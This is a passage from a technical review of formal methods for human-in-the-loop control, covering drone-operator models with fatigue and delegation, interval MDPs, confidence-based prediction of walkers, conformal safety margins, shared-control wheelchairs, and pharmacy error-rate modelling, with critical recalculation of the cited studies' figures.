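Makeig and Inlow found that the men's performance swung widely over periods of minutes within a session, rather than dropping once and then staying constant. One man stopped responding for three to four minutes, then resumed, and afterwards could not remember having stopped. At ten targets per minute, he missed at least about 30 in a row. A listener who detected each target independently with probability 0.75 would almost never miss that many in a row.

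A single factor *f* can reproduce the average number of misses but not these lapses. This factor may be good enough for estimating the average mission time, which depends little on fatigue. Leaving out lapses matters more for a probability bound, because several poor images in a row could make a mission miss its deadline. The model's workload has the same weakness, since it changes at random with every attempt, while a real operator may be busy for an hour. To represent lapses, the designer could add an inattentive state that lasts for several attempts, similar to the attention levels in Fu and Topcu's model.

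The controller would then have to detect a lapse. Makeig, Elliott and Postal built a system that used a person's brain waves to estimate how likely they were to miss the next target. They trained it separately for each of six participants, because the same formula did not work well for everyone. When the estimated chance of a miss exceeded a threshold, usually 40%, the system sounded an alarm in the participant's headphones. Four of the six said the alarm helped them keep up their performance. Their reports are weak evidence of a benefit, but the system shows that a machine could estimate fatigue from a measurement instead of from a count of tasks.

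### Later versions and tests with people

*Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) is a journal version of the study. Its abstract describes the same drone scenario and the same two kinds of model, and adds that a detailed case study demonstrates the method. The abstract mentions no trial with operators.

The invented numbers also reappeared in a later model file on the PRISM website, which uses a smaller map but keeps the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and the fatigue factor of 0.7. Fatigue now begins after 100 attempts or a multiple of 100, instead of the ten in the original example. The file gives no source for any of these values, which are convenient for testing software but are still not measurements.

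Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, collected data from people for a related problem. An attacker can feed a drone false GPS signals and gradually lead it off course. The operator can detect this by comparing the drone's camera view with the map at its reported position. Elfar and colleagues wanted to compute both a route and the best times to ask the operator for this check.

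They first tested whether people could do the task. In a simulator, 36 participants made 641 checks, comparing road patterns in 59% of them, terrain in 24% and landmarks in 17%. The error rate was 15% for road patterns, 20% for terrain and 19% for landmarks. Participants were right in about 83% of all checks. This is close to the 0.85 that Feng and colleagues assumed for a rested operator, but the tasks differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

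The probabilities in the planning model came from a separate survey, in which participants rated how similar pairs of places looked. Elfar and colleagues trained a program to predict these ratings from features such as road density and terrain type. When the predicted similarity of two places was high, the model gave the operator a low probability of noticing that the drone was at the wrong one. The operator's accuracy therefore varied across the map, and the planner could send the drone past places where a check was more likely to succeed.

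On a grid of 100 cells, the best guaranteed chance of a correct check tended to fall the longer the drone flew without a check. Under the worst attack, the model could guarantee some chance of reaching the target only if the drone had more than four checks. The model left out workload and skill, although the simulator missions had included both high and low workloads. It used better data than Feng and colleagues had, but it modelled a simpler operator, who never tires and does not vary from one mission to the next.

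Elfar and colleagues then asked people to evaluate the computed plans. Participants saw a picture of the target and pictures of two places where an attacked drone might end up, one for the shortest route and one for the safest. They said which place was harder to confuse with the target. One group tended to pick the place from the safest route, as the model predicted. The other group showed no clear preference, and its members explained that they had too little time to look at all the pictures. Participants in both groups judged still images and did not fly missions with the computed plans, so the test did not measure whether operators who used these plans would detect more attacks.

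## Guarantees when the operator model is uncertain or wrong, from 2015

The drone plans described so far depend on knowing how often the operator picks each road. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may be hard to obtain and enforce, and that an operator may redirect the drone to deal with something nobody foresaw. In the second half of their 2015 study, they therefore drop the probabilities and look for a plan that works whatever the operator chooses.

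### A game between drone and operator

The model becomes a stochastic game, an MDP in which a second player makes some of the choices. The operator chooses the road at each checkpoint and the angle at which the drone leaves each waypoint, and the controller makes the drone's other choices. Workload, fatigue and image quality remain random. The drone's strategy wins if it meets the specification whatever strategy the operator follows.

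For mission time, the equation for the MDP still applies wherever the drone chooses. Where the operator chooses, a maximum replaces the minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Feng and colleagues thus calculate as if the operator wanted to delay the mission, though they do not believe that operators are hostile. They use this worst case because it covers every operator, whatever the reasons for their choices.

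Worst-case analysis can make harmless choices left to the operator look dangerous. In the MDP, the drone leaves w5 at a random angle, and one angle in eight lies in a danger zone. In the game, the operator picks the angle, so the worst-case calculation has to count a visit to the zone every time the drone leaves w5. Assuming the worst is more realistic when the opponent is hostile, as in the game that Elfar and colleagues used, where an attacker falsifies the drone's position.

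### The delegation probability

An operator with complete freedom could prevent the drone from ever covering all the waypoints. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the operator sends it from w2 to w6 to w5 and back to w2 forever. They consider this unrealistic and add a delegation probability, *d*, which is the probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone at each checkpoint. Because *d* is not tied to any particular road, a designer can measure it in training or on past missions and use it on a new map.

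Its effect on the mission to w1, w2 and w6 is easy to work out if repeated images are left out. The drone first flies to w2, which takes 120 units of time. Let *X* be the worst-case expected time from there to w6. If the operator delegates, the drone takes the direct road through the danger zone, which takes 180 units. If not, the most obstructive choice is a road that leads away from w6. The drone can then do no better than turn round, at a cost of 120 units, and face the same decision again:

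X = d · 180 + (1 − d) · (120 + X)

This gives *X* = 60 + 120/*d*, and the whole mission takes 180 + 120/*d*.

| Delegation probability | Worst-case expected time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 420 |
| 0.25 | 660 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 |
| 0 | No limit |

Feng and colleagues plot this time for *d* from 0.4 to 1, on a scale from 300 to 500 units, which is consistent with the formula.

Assuming less about the operator lengthens the mission only slightly if the operator delegates often. When the operator picked the direct road half the time and the other three roads equally often, the mission took 390 units. With *d* = 0.5, the drone also gets the direct road at least half the time, but the designer knows nothing about the operator's other choices, and the mission takes only 30 units longer.

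When delegation is rare, the worst-case time rises steeply, and so does the amount of data needed to estimate it. If an operator delegated 5 of 100 recorded decisions, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.016 to 0.11, and the corresponding worst-case time ranges from about 1,200 to 7,500 units.

The formula also assumes that *d* is the same at every visit. An operator who delegates half of all decisions may delegate only at easy crossings and always choose at w2. For this operator, *d* at w2 is zero, and the guarantee of 420 units does not hold. Feng and colleagues suggest letting *d* depend on workload and fatigue, since a busy or tired operator may delegate more often.

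### Where the figure of 3,500 comes from

Feng and colleagues report an expected time of about 3,500 units for an operator who delegates nothing, almost nine times the roughly 400 units with fixed probabilities. This finite time is hard to reconcile with their remark that a free operator could keep the drone circling forever.

The two statements might refer to different missions. A drone looping through w2, w6 and w5 never reaches w3 or w4, so it fails a mission to all six waypoints, but it would complete the mission to w1, w2 and w6. However, in the game file that PRISM publishes, a free operator can block the smaller mission too. If the drone goes to w2 first, the operator can keep it from reaching w6 by picking r5 at w2 and r4 at w5. If the drone goes to w6 first, the operator can keep it from reaching w2 by picking r3 at both w6 and w5.

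The worst case in the published model therefore has no finite time. The figure of 3,500 either comes from a version with a more restricted operator or is a mistake. Under the formula, that figure would correspond to a delegation probability of just under 0.04. The same doubt applies to the study's trade-off curves, which include one for zero delegation on a time axis that ends at 1,200.

(The game file also contains a slip. A tired operator with a high workload always gets a good image, because both random outcomes have the same result. The file therefore understates the effect of fatigue.)

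### Admissible operating regions

Using fixed probabilities assumes that the designer knows the operator's habits exactly, while the unrestricted game assumes nothing about them. Feng and colleagues propose a compromise called the admissible operating region, which is the set of probability distributions over the operator's choices under which the plan must still work.

Suppose an operator at a checkpoint chooses among three roads, which lead to the goal in 60, 120 and 300 time units. Each possible habit is a triple of probabilities, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and all such triples form a triangle. An MDP uses a single point in this triangle. The unrestricted game uses the whole triangle, including the corner where the operator always picks the slowest road, so the guaranteed time is 300.

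Now suppose that records from several operators suggest a smaller triangle with these corners:

| Corner | Calculation | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 42 + 24 + 30 | 96 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 30 + 36 + 60 | 126 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 24 + 48 + 60 | 132 |

The guaranteed time falls from 300 to 132. Checking the corners is enough, because the expected time is a weighted average of the road times and every other point in the region is a mixture of the corners.

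The guarantee also holds if the operator's habits change from one visit to the next, as long as they stay inside the region. A guarantee based on a single measured distribution does not cover such changes.

Feng and colleagues also describe how to improve the region step by step. The designer finds the corner that limits performance, studies how people really behave there, corrects the region and repeats the calculation until the result is good enough. In the example, the limiting corner is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If new observations justify replacing it with (0.45, 0.4, 0.15), that corner's time falls to 120, but the guaranteed time falls only to 126 because (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes the limiting corner and the next one to study. More data about the operators at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would not improve the guarantee.

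This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget for experiments with people, but Feng and colleagues proposed it without testing it on anyone. It also has a statistical weakness, because a designer who re-measures only the corners that give bad results, and stops when the result looks good, will correct errors that made the result look too bad but keep those that made it look too good.

The corners also need a margin for sampling error. If the 0.2 in (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) comes from 100 decisions, its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.28. If the operator takes the slowest road with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.36, the expected time is 149, above the supposed guarantee of 132.

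The worst-case corner depends on the drone's goal. Suppose again that an operator at w2 picks the road through the danger zone with probability *q* between 0.4 and 0.6. The fastest plan takes longest at *q* = 0.4 (420 units), while the plan that avoids every danger zone takes longest at *q* = 0.6 (1,200 units). A designer would therefore have to study cautious operators to improve the first guarantee and bold ones to improve the second.

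### Intervals in place of probabilities

Software can handle such regions most easily if the designer gives a range for each probability, which makes the model an interval MDP. PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone* gives the example of an action with two outcomes, one with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other between 0.1 and 0.2. PRISM can compute the best plan for either the least or the most favourable values in these ranges.

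The uncertainty in the tutorial comes from wind. A drone has to fly past obstacles, and the designer knows less about the wind towards the right-hand side of the map. A detour through that area keeps the drone away from the obstacles but exposes it to the less certain wind. Once the uncertainty is large enough, the drone flies close to the obstacles instead under the worst-case plan.

Suppose a controller can hand an emergency to one of two operators. Records show that Anna averts the accident with a probability between 0.93 and 0.95. Ben is new, so his range is wider, from 0.90 to 0.99. The middle of his range is slightly higher, but a worst-case planner chooses Anna because her lower bound is higher. If emergencies occur in 2% of missions, the worst-case accident risk per mission is 0.0014 with Anna and 0.0020 with Ben. The planner would keep choosing Anna even if Ben were better, and would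 never collect the data that could show it.

Interval MDPs usually let the worst case differ from state to state, which can be too pessimistic for a person with consistent habits. Suppose a cautious operator takes 100 units at one checkpoint and 40 at the next, while a bold operator takes 40 and then 100. Both total 140, but picking the worst value at each checkpoint separately gives 200, the total for an operator who is cautious at the first checkpoint and bold at the second.

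The calculation can also be too optimistic if the ranges are ordinary confidence intervals. The probability that twenty independent 95% intervals all contain their true values is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To be 95% sure that all twenty do, the designer needs intervals of about 99.75% each, which are wider and so produce a more pessimistic worst case.

### Uncertainty about what people want

The uncertainty can also be about the operator's goals. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) keep the probabilities of an MDP fixed and put intervals on the importance of each objective. Their method is therefore not an interval MDP, although the two look similar.

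In their example, a rescue robot has to reach a victim by a short route while avoiding fires. The weight of distance lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight of risk between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the weights must add up to one, they range from equal weights to 0.2 for distance and 0.8 for risk. With equal weights, the best route has an expected length of 6.66 road blocks and passes an expected 1.12 fires. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the best route has an expected length of 8.89 blocks and passes no fires.

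Chen and colleagues then compute a "multi-strategy", which may allow several actions in the same situation. Any way of choosing among the allowed actions keeps the expected distance and risk within the bounds set by the two extremes. The software looks for the multi-strategy that forbids the fewest actions. If fire blocks one road, the robot can take another allowed road without a new calculation.

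They also applied the method to a version of the drone mission with 113,901 states. With narrow intervals, only one state had more than one allowed action. With wide intervals, 5,996 states did, and the calculation took 44 seconds. A model of cooperating agents with only 12,475 states produced no result within an hour, so size was not the only difficulty.

To test whether people liked the results, Chen and colleagues recruited 100 participants online. Each participant stated their preferences about distance, risk and package collection in four ways, such as entering percentages or comparing pairs of routes, which gave a range of weights for that person. Participants then compared routes on three maps. They preferred a route based on their own weights to an arbitrary route about 63% of the time. In 71% of their answers, they rated multi-strategies as more informative than single routes, but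 they did not significantly prefer multi-strategies overall.

This is modest support, because people still chose the arbitrary routes more than a third of the time, even though those routes were designed to violate their preferences. The study also had no comparison with routes based on a single set of weights from one method, so it cannot show that the intervals themselves helped. The reported statistics treat 300 choices by 100 people as independent. This hardly matters for the 63% result, but it does matter for the finding that multi-strategies were more satisfying 56% of the time, which was barely significant.

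The participants judged drawings of routes and did not supervise a robot. Their answers are evidence about what people want from a plan, but not about what an operator would do while the robot carries it out.

### Losing confidence in a model during use

All these methods fix the uncertainty before the machine starts. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) lets a small drone adjust the uncertainty while it watches a person walking in a room it has to cross. The person is a passer-by, not an operator, but the method could work with any model that scores a person's possible actions.

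The drone assumes that people tend to walk straight to a goal. It gives each possible step *u* from position *x* a score Q, which is higher the less total walking the step leads to, and predicts

P(u | x) = e^(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ e^(β·Q(x, u′))

where the sum covers all possible steps *u′*. Other researchers call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person who seems irrational may simply have a reason that the model leaves out. With a high β, the drone expects the person to take the best step almost every time. With a β near zero, it considers all steps about equally likely.

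The drone starts with a range of possible values for β and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after every observation. In a simplified example, β is either 0.05 or 10, and the person can step one metre towards a distant goal, to the left, to the right or away from it. Compared with a step towards the goal, a sideways step makes the whole walk about one metre longer and a step away makes it two metres longer.

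| Step | Probability if β = 0.05 | Probability if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0.26 | 0.9999 |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.00005 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.00005 |
| Away from the goal | 0.24 | Almost 0 |

If both values of β are equally likely at first, one step towards the goal raises the probability of the high value to 79%, and three raise it to 98%. A sideways first step instead lowers it to about 0.02%, and the person would then have to take about seven steps towards the goal before the high value was again more likely. Confidence therefore falls much faster than it rises. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so that confidence can recover when the person becomes predictable again.

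The robot can also consider several possible goals at once and learn which one the person is heading for. Its confidence then falls only if none of the goals explains the person's movements.

### From confidence to a safety margin

The drone plans a path on which the estimated probability of a collision is at most 1%. For each moment, it adds up the predicted probability of every position in which the person could touch the drone. The calculation allows for the furthest that wind and the drone's own dynamics could push it off its planned path. When confidence falls, the predictions spread over a larger area, and the drone has to keep further away from the person to stay within the 1% limit.

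Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with a drone. They compared the adjustable β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adjustable version almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner. When people went to an unknown goal, the three versions kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

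In the coffee-spill test, the version with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adjustable version did, although it might be expected to be slow but safe. One plausible reason is that it assumes people step at random and so go nowhere on average, which makes the drone underestimate how far a purposeful walker will get.

Having low confidence in a model is therefore different from planning for the worst case, and the difference would matter even more for an operator who chooses roads. In the drone mission with *q* = 0.5, the plan that avoids danger zones takes 1,020 time units. If the controller loses confidence in this model and treats the four roads at w2 as equally likely, the predicted time falls to 780, so the prediction becomes more optimistic just when the controller has reason to doubt it.

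The 1% limit is also weaker than it sounds. To save time, the drone estimates the risk of a whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment:

P(collision on the path) ≈ largest P(collision at time t)

If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten moments, the estimated overall risk is 0.9%, but the true overall risk can be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues say the approximation "will err on the side of optimism", and they rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

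Replanning helps only if the drone has time to get out of the way. The drone plans to fly at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 m/s. It must stay outside a square that extends 0.15 m to each side of the person. Moving 0.15 m sideways takes the drone 0.6 s, and the person walks 0.6 m in that time. If someone less than about 0.75 m away suddenly turns and walks straight at the drone, it can't move away in time, even if its confidence in the model of the person drops immediately.

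The model also assumes that people do not react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues argue that someone who avoids it would only make the flight safer. The recorded walkers could not react to a simulated drone, so the comparison does not test this claim. The team also flew a real drone around a person, but as a demonstration, not a measured experiment.

### Safety margins based on past errors

A designer can also set a margin without trusting the operator model's probabilities at all. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, uses only a record of how wrong earlier predictions were. Suppose a robot has predicted the walks of *n* people, and the designer has noted the largest error for each person. To cover a new person with probability at least 1 − α, the designer sorts the errors and uses the one at position

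(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 people and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest prediction error. If that error is 0.6 m, the robot keeps 0.6 m away from the predicted path, plus the space the person and the robot take up.

The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor, although the errors and the margin are then larger. But it requires the new person to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the errors would be equally likely in any order. Several walks by the same person do not count as several people. With the 16 people in the study by Fisac and colleagues, even a margin equal to the largest error would cover a new person with a guaranteed probability of only 16/17, or 94%. Guaranteeing 99% would require at least 99 people.

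Exchangeability fails if people's behaviour changes. People may walk differently in a new building or after months with the robot, and the robot's own movements may change what they do. A margin that covered 95% of people last year might then cover only 80%, and the calculation would not show the drop.

The robot can instead adjust the margin after each prediction, for example by widening it by 19 cm when the prediction error exceeds it and narrowing it by 1 cm otherwise. If the errors have some upper limit, the margin cannot grow or shrink forever, so the increases and decreases must balance in the long run. They balance when one prediction error in twenty exceeds the margin, because 19 × 0.05 = 1 × 0.95.

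This 5% rate holds even if people change their behaviour repeatedly, but it is a long-run average and does not limit the risk at any particular moment. Failures can cluster just after a change, while the margin is still too narrow. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for an assistant that occasionally interrupts its operator at a bad time, but it is a poor basis for preventing collisions, because the robot would widen its margin only after coming too close.

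## Learning operator models from behaviour and simulation, from 2016

Worst-case plans and safety margins limit the harm from a wrong operator model, but the designer still needs a model to start from. Feng and colleagues made up the probabilities for their drone operator, and Fu and Topcu did the same for their robot arm. Since 2016, researchers have tried to replace such numbers with better ones by recording people at work and inferring a strategy from the recordings, asking an expert to rate working conditions, or putting questions to a simulated person. Recording takes many hours of each operator's time. A questionnaire or a simulation takes much less, but provides little information about any particular operator.

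### A wheelchair with two drivers

Jansen and colleagues studied a powered wheelchair in a room divided into a grid. The user steers from the lower left corner to an exit at the upper right, while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves at random. The designer has data on how the cleaner tends to move, but the user does not know these tendencies and may steer into its path. A user who cannot work a joystick may give commands through a brain-computer interface, which sometimes misreads them.

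Unlike in the handover methods of 2014, the person and the machine both issue a command at every step, and software blends the two. Because "up" and "right" have no sensible average, the method describes each side by probabilities. If σ_h(s, a) is the probability that the person chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and σ_a(s, a) is the same for the machine, the blended strategy is

σ_ha(s, a) = b(s) · σ_h(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) · σ_a(s, a)

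The blending function *b* sets how much the person's commands count in each situation. A value of 1 gives the person full control and 0 gives it to the machine. Near the vacuum cleaner, *b* might be 0.1. The software then picks the wheelchair's movement at random from the blended probabilities, so a user who presses "left" there has only a one in ten chance of going left, unless the machine also favours left.

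According to research cited in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), people usually want to keep as much control as possible. The designer therefore looks for a blended strategy that meets the specification and differs as little as possible from the person's own.

A small example from Jansen and colleagues shows how this works. A robot fails if two steps in a row go wrong. At each step, a risky action goes wrong with probability 0.6 and a careful one with probability 0.4. A person who picks between them at random fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the specification allows only 0.21. Each step may therefore go wrong with a probability of at most √0.21, or about 0.458, which means choosing the risky action 29% of the time instead of 50%. How cautious the machine has to be depends on the person's weight:

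| Weight of the person's commands | Machine's probability of the risky action | Blended probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | No value works | At least 0.30 |

With a weight of 0.6, the person alone contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is too much even if the machine never takes a risk. The highest weight that works is 0.582, so a designer who wants to leave the person more control has to relax the specification.

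### Inferring a strategy from commands

The calculation needs the person's probabilities in every situation. Even an 8 × 8 grid with one moving obstacle has 2,304 states, and no participant will visit them all often enough for researchers to measure the probabilities directly. Both wheelchair papers fill the gaps with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goal that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that achieves a given goal.

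The method assumes that the person weighs features of each situation, such as the distances to the exit and the obstacle. It finds the weights that make the recorded commands most likely. As in the walking model of Fisac and colleagues, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its score.

In a simplified case, suppose a user chooses between two routes that pass the cleaner at the same distance, and picks the one that is two steps shorter 95% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1, so saving two steps adds ln 19 = 2.94 to a route's score, or 1.47 per step. In a second choice, one route is again two steps shorter but also passes one cell closer to the cleaner, and the user picks it 80% of the time. Those odds are 4 to 1, which gives a score difference of ln 4 = 1.39, so passing one cell closer must lower the score by 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55. The designer can now predict a choice the user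 has never faced. If one route is one step shorter and one cell closer, the difference in score is 1.47 − 1.55 = −0.08, and the user should pick it about 48% of the time.

To estimate how many recordings this takes, the researchers use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. For an error of at most γ with 99% confidence, the number of samples is

n = ln(200) / (2γ²)

This gives 265 samples for an error of 0.1 in the probability of reaching the exit safely, and 1,060 for an error of 0.05. The papers count each command as one sample, but the inequality requires independent samples, and successive commands on the same trip are closely related. Crossing the grid takes at least 14 moves, so 1,060 commands amount to at most 75 trips. If each trip counts as one sample, the same formula guarantees only that the error is within about 0.19. The papers don't report how many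 commands each participant gave.

More data also cannot correct a poor choice of features. For example, if a user stays near the wall because it feels safer, but the model's only features are the exit and the obstacle, the inferred weights will be wrong no matter how long the user is recorded.

### Finding the smallest correction

The designer wants the smallest δ for which some blended strategy meets the specification while

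|σ_ha(s, a) − σ_h(s, a)| ≤ δ

in every situation and for every action. A direct calculation is hard because it multiplies unknown choice probabilities by unknown chances of success. Jansen and colleagues could solve it exactly only for very small examples. For the wheelchair they used a greedy method that alters the person's strategy bit by bit until it meets the specification, without guaranteeing the smallest change.

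Cubuktepe and colleagues found a formulation that does guarantee it. Their unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the wheelchair takes action *a* in situation *s*. If x(s) is the total over all actions, the limit on the change becomes

|x(s, a) − x(s) · σ_h(s, a)| ≤ δ · x(s)

For a fixed δ this is a linear problem, and standard software can quickly check whether it has a solution. The program tries δ = 0.5, moves down to 0.25 if that works or up to 0.75 if it does not, and keeps halving the remaining range. Ten rounds locate the smallest δ that works to within 0.001.

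Five people steered the wheelchair in a simple computer simulation. The papers give detailed results for one of them, whose inferred strategy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, below the 0.7 that the specification required. In the 2016 calculation, the machine's strategy alone achieved 0.906 and the blended strategy 0.747. In the 2019 comparison, the greedy method changed some of the person's choice probabilities by as much as 0.15, whereas the new method needed to change none by more than 0.03.

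Changes of at most 0.03 can raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points because the method limits only the largest change. The software can therefore alter nearly every choice slightly, and a trip involves at least 14 choices. A user might prefer one large correction beside the vacuum cleaner to small ones all the way across the room. Cubuktepe and colleagues mention an alternative that permits larger changes in situations the wheelchair is rarely in, but they did not ask users which method they preferred.

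Jansen and colleagues calculated the success probabilities from the model. They also let one participant drive again with blended commands, and report that the software mostly corrected the participant's deliberately bad choices. They do not say how many trips or crashes there were. The test also falls outside the guarantee, which assumes that the person keeps following the strategy inferred from the earlier recordings.

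### The same method for a patrolling drone

For the 2019 paper, three more people directed a drone in AMASE, a simulator from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The drone had to visit three regions in turn, repeatedly, while avoiding restricted zones and two enemy drones. The strategy inferred from the participants' commands failed about half the time. Raising its chance of success to 0.7 required changing the participants' choice probabilities by at most 0.038, and raising it to 0.9 required changing them by at most 0.093. The greedy method needed a change of 0.418 to reach 0.7 and found no solution for 0.9 within an hour.

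A time limit made a much larger difference. The table shows the largest change to any choice when the drone also had to reach the next region within a certain average time:

| Required chance of success | Limit of 20 | Limit of 40 | Limit of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.598 | 0.163 | 0.100 |

With the strictest requirements, an action that the operator chose 80% of the time could drop to 20%. The operator would then have little influence at some points of the flight, even though the software had found the smallest possible correction. A designer can use such a table before building anything to see how much control each requirement would take away from the operator.

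Cubuktepe and colleagues also altered the inferred strategy by up to 0.5 per choice and repeated the calculation. The necessary correction stayed between 0.032 and 0.037 for the 0.7 target, but the machine's own strategy changed by up to 0.51. The method can therefore suit a different operator if it has that operator's data. The experiment does not test how well a machine strategy computed for one operator would work with another.

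The computation is manageable but grows quickly. A 20 × 20 wheelchair grid, with 40,000 states, took 28 minutes. In the 2016 version, adding a second moving obstacle to the 8 × 8 grid raised the number of states to 82,944, and the computer ran out of memory.

All of this assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the person gives every command in order to meet the specification and does not behave differently because the machine is helping. The recordings cannot show whether the second assumption holds, because the participants made them without help.

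### Patterns in everyday records

Simulator sessions are expensive because each participant has to come in to perform the task, but some machines already record what their users do. In a 2015 study described by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, Chen, Feng and colleagues applied machine learning to a clinical dataset to find typical patterns of behaviour among people with diabetes who use insulin pumps. They then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate how each pattern would affect a patient's glucose levels. Some patients could improve their glucose control considerably by switching to another pattern. This finding could help in teaching patients and organising peer support.

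Grouping people by pattern reduces the amount of data needed from each person. A designer who already knows the common patterns only has to find out which one a new patient follows, instead of estimating every probability again. The resulting model describes the group, so it leaves out habits particular to the patient. This is a sensible compromise when the alternative is the library of individual habits that Feng and colleagues proposed for drone operators, which would take years to fill.

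The study used its operator model to advise the operator and left the pump's controller unchanged. To synthesise a controller from the same patterns, a designer would also need to know how patients respond when the pump behaves differently. Clinical records contain this information only if the pumps' behaviour varied during data collection. The predicted benefit of switching patterns is calculated for a patient who adopts the new one, and does not include an estimate of how many patients would manage to do so.

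Software records even more about its users than medical devices do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also cite Andrei, Calder and colleagues, who inferred models of activity from the logs of a mobile app with thousands of users and then checked hypotheses about how people used it. Sampling error is a much smaller problem with thousands of users than with five wheelchair drivers, but the logs still record only what people did with the existing design.

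### Turning an expert's judgement into error rates

In some workplaces, researchers cannot record enough behaviour. In *The Development of A Next-Generation Human Reliability Analysis*, Zheng, Bolton and colleagues describe this problem in US community pharmacies, where patient privacy restricts observers, most pharmacies are private businesses that need not share their data, and staff often do not report mistakes that caused no harm. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated error rates from an expert's assessment of the working conditions.

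They used CREAM, a method by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, which assumes that performance depends more on the conditions of work than on the task itself. For every task, the expert rates nine conditions, including training, available time, interruptions and the number of simultaneous goals. Seven of the conditions can improve performance, reduce it or make no significant difference. The other two, the number of goals and the time of day, can only reduce it or make no significant difference. CREAM adjusts four of the ratings because they depend on others, counts the improving and reducing conditions, and assigns the task to one of four modes:

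| Mode | How the person works | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Considers the whole situation | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | Follows known procedures | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | Plans little and acts inefficiently | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Acts almost at random | 0.1 to 1 |

On its own, CREAM treats these conditions as fixed. Zheng and colleagues put the error rates into a PRISM model of the whole procedure, from when a prescription arrives to when the patient receives the medicine. The model includes prescriptions that are already wrong when they arrive, checks by the pharmacist, and workloads that change during the day. PRISM then calculates how likely an error is to get past every check.

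The calculation is exact, but the input ranges are wide, and multiplying them makes them wider. Suppose one person fills a prescription and another checks it, both working independently in tactical mode. The chance that both make an error lies between 0.001² = 0.000001 and 0.1² = 0.01. This range spans a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 for one person.

Zheng, Bolton and Daly report in *Extended SAFPH℞ (Systems Analysis for Formal Pharmaceutical Human Reliability)* that, for the full procedure, the model predicted that between 0.001% and 2.9% of prescriptions would reach patients with an error. Published studies have found rates of 0.057%, 1.7% and 11%. The predicted range includes the first two, but this is weak support for the model because the upper end of the range is about 2,800 times the lower end.

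Zheng and colleagues tried several kinds of average to get a single figure. The ordinary average of the two ends is 1.44%, close to the study that found 1.7%. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.054%, close to the study that found 0.057%. The method can therefore match either study, depending on the average used. They compared their results with the 1.7% study because it also reports where in the procedure errors begin, and concluded that the ordinary average was the most accurate. Since the lower end is almost zero, this average is about half the upper end.

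They also tested two more detailed versions of CREAM that produce single figures directly. Both start from a basic error rate, such as 0.07 for failing to notice something, and multiply it by factors for the conditions. Neither predicted the published rates as consistently as the ordinary average did.

All the ratings came from one expert, Christopher Daly, who was also a co-author. CREAM normally allows a single analyst, but changing one rating can move a task from tactical to opportunistic and raise its highest error rate from 0.1 to 0.5. Ratings from a second, independent expert would have shown how much the predictions depend on the rater.

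An earlier, simpler model in *A Formal Human Reliability Analysis of a Community Pharmacy Dispensing Procedure*, by Zheng, Bolton and colleagues, produced an average error rate of 1.63%. This is very close to 1.7%, but it includes expected error rates for the parts of the procedure that the model left out.

A designer could use such ranges as intervals in a worst-case plan. In the emergency handover example, handing over met the specification only if the operator failed at most 5% of the time. An operator in strategic mode would qualify, since the error rate is at most 1%. In tactical mode the rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, so a worst-case plan would rule out the handover. The expert's ratings would be enough to distinguish these two cases, but too coarse to determine whether a particular operator in tactical mode meets the 5% limit. They are better suited to comparing two procedures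 under the same conditions than to proving a probability bound.

### Questioning a simulated driver

Rare, dangerous situations matter most for safety, but records of past behaviour contain few examples of them. A designer can put a simulated person in these situations as often as they like. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, uses a driver simulated in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, ACT-R takes in information, applies one rule and may start an action. Its settings include how quickly memories fade and how much random noise affects decisions.

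The simulated driver follows another car on a single-lane road. It watches its time headway and adjusts its acceleration *a* by

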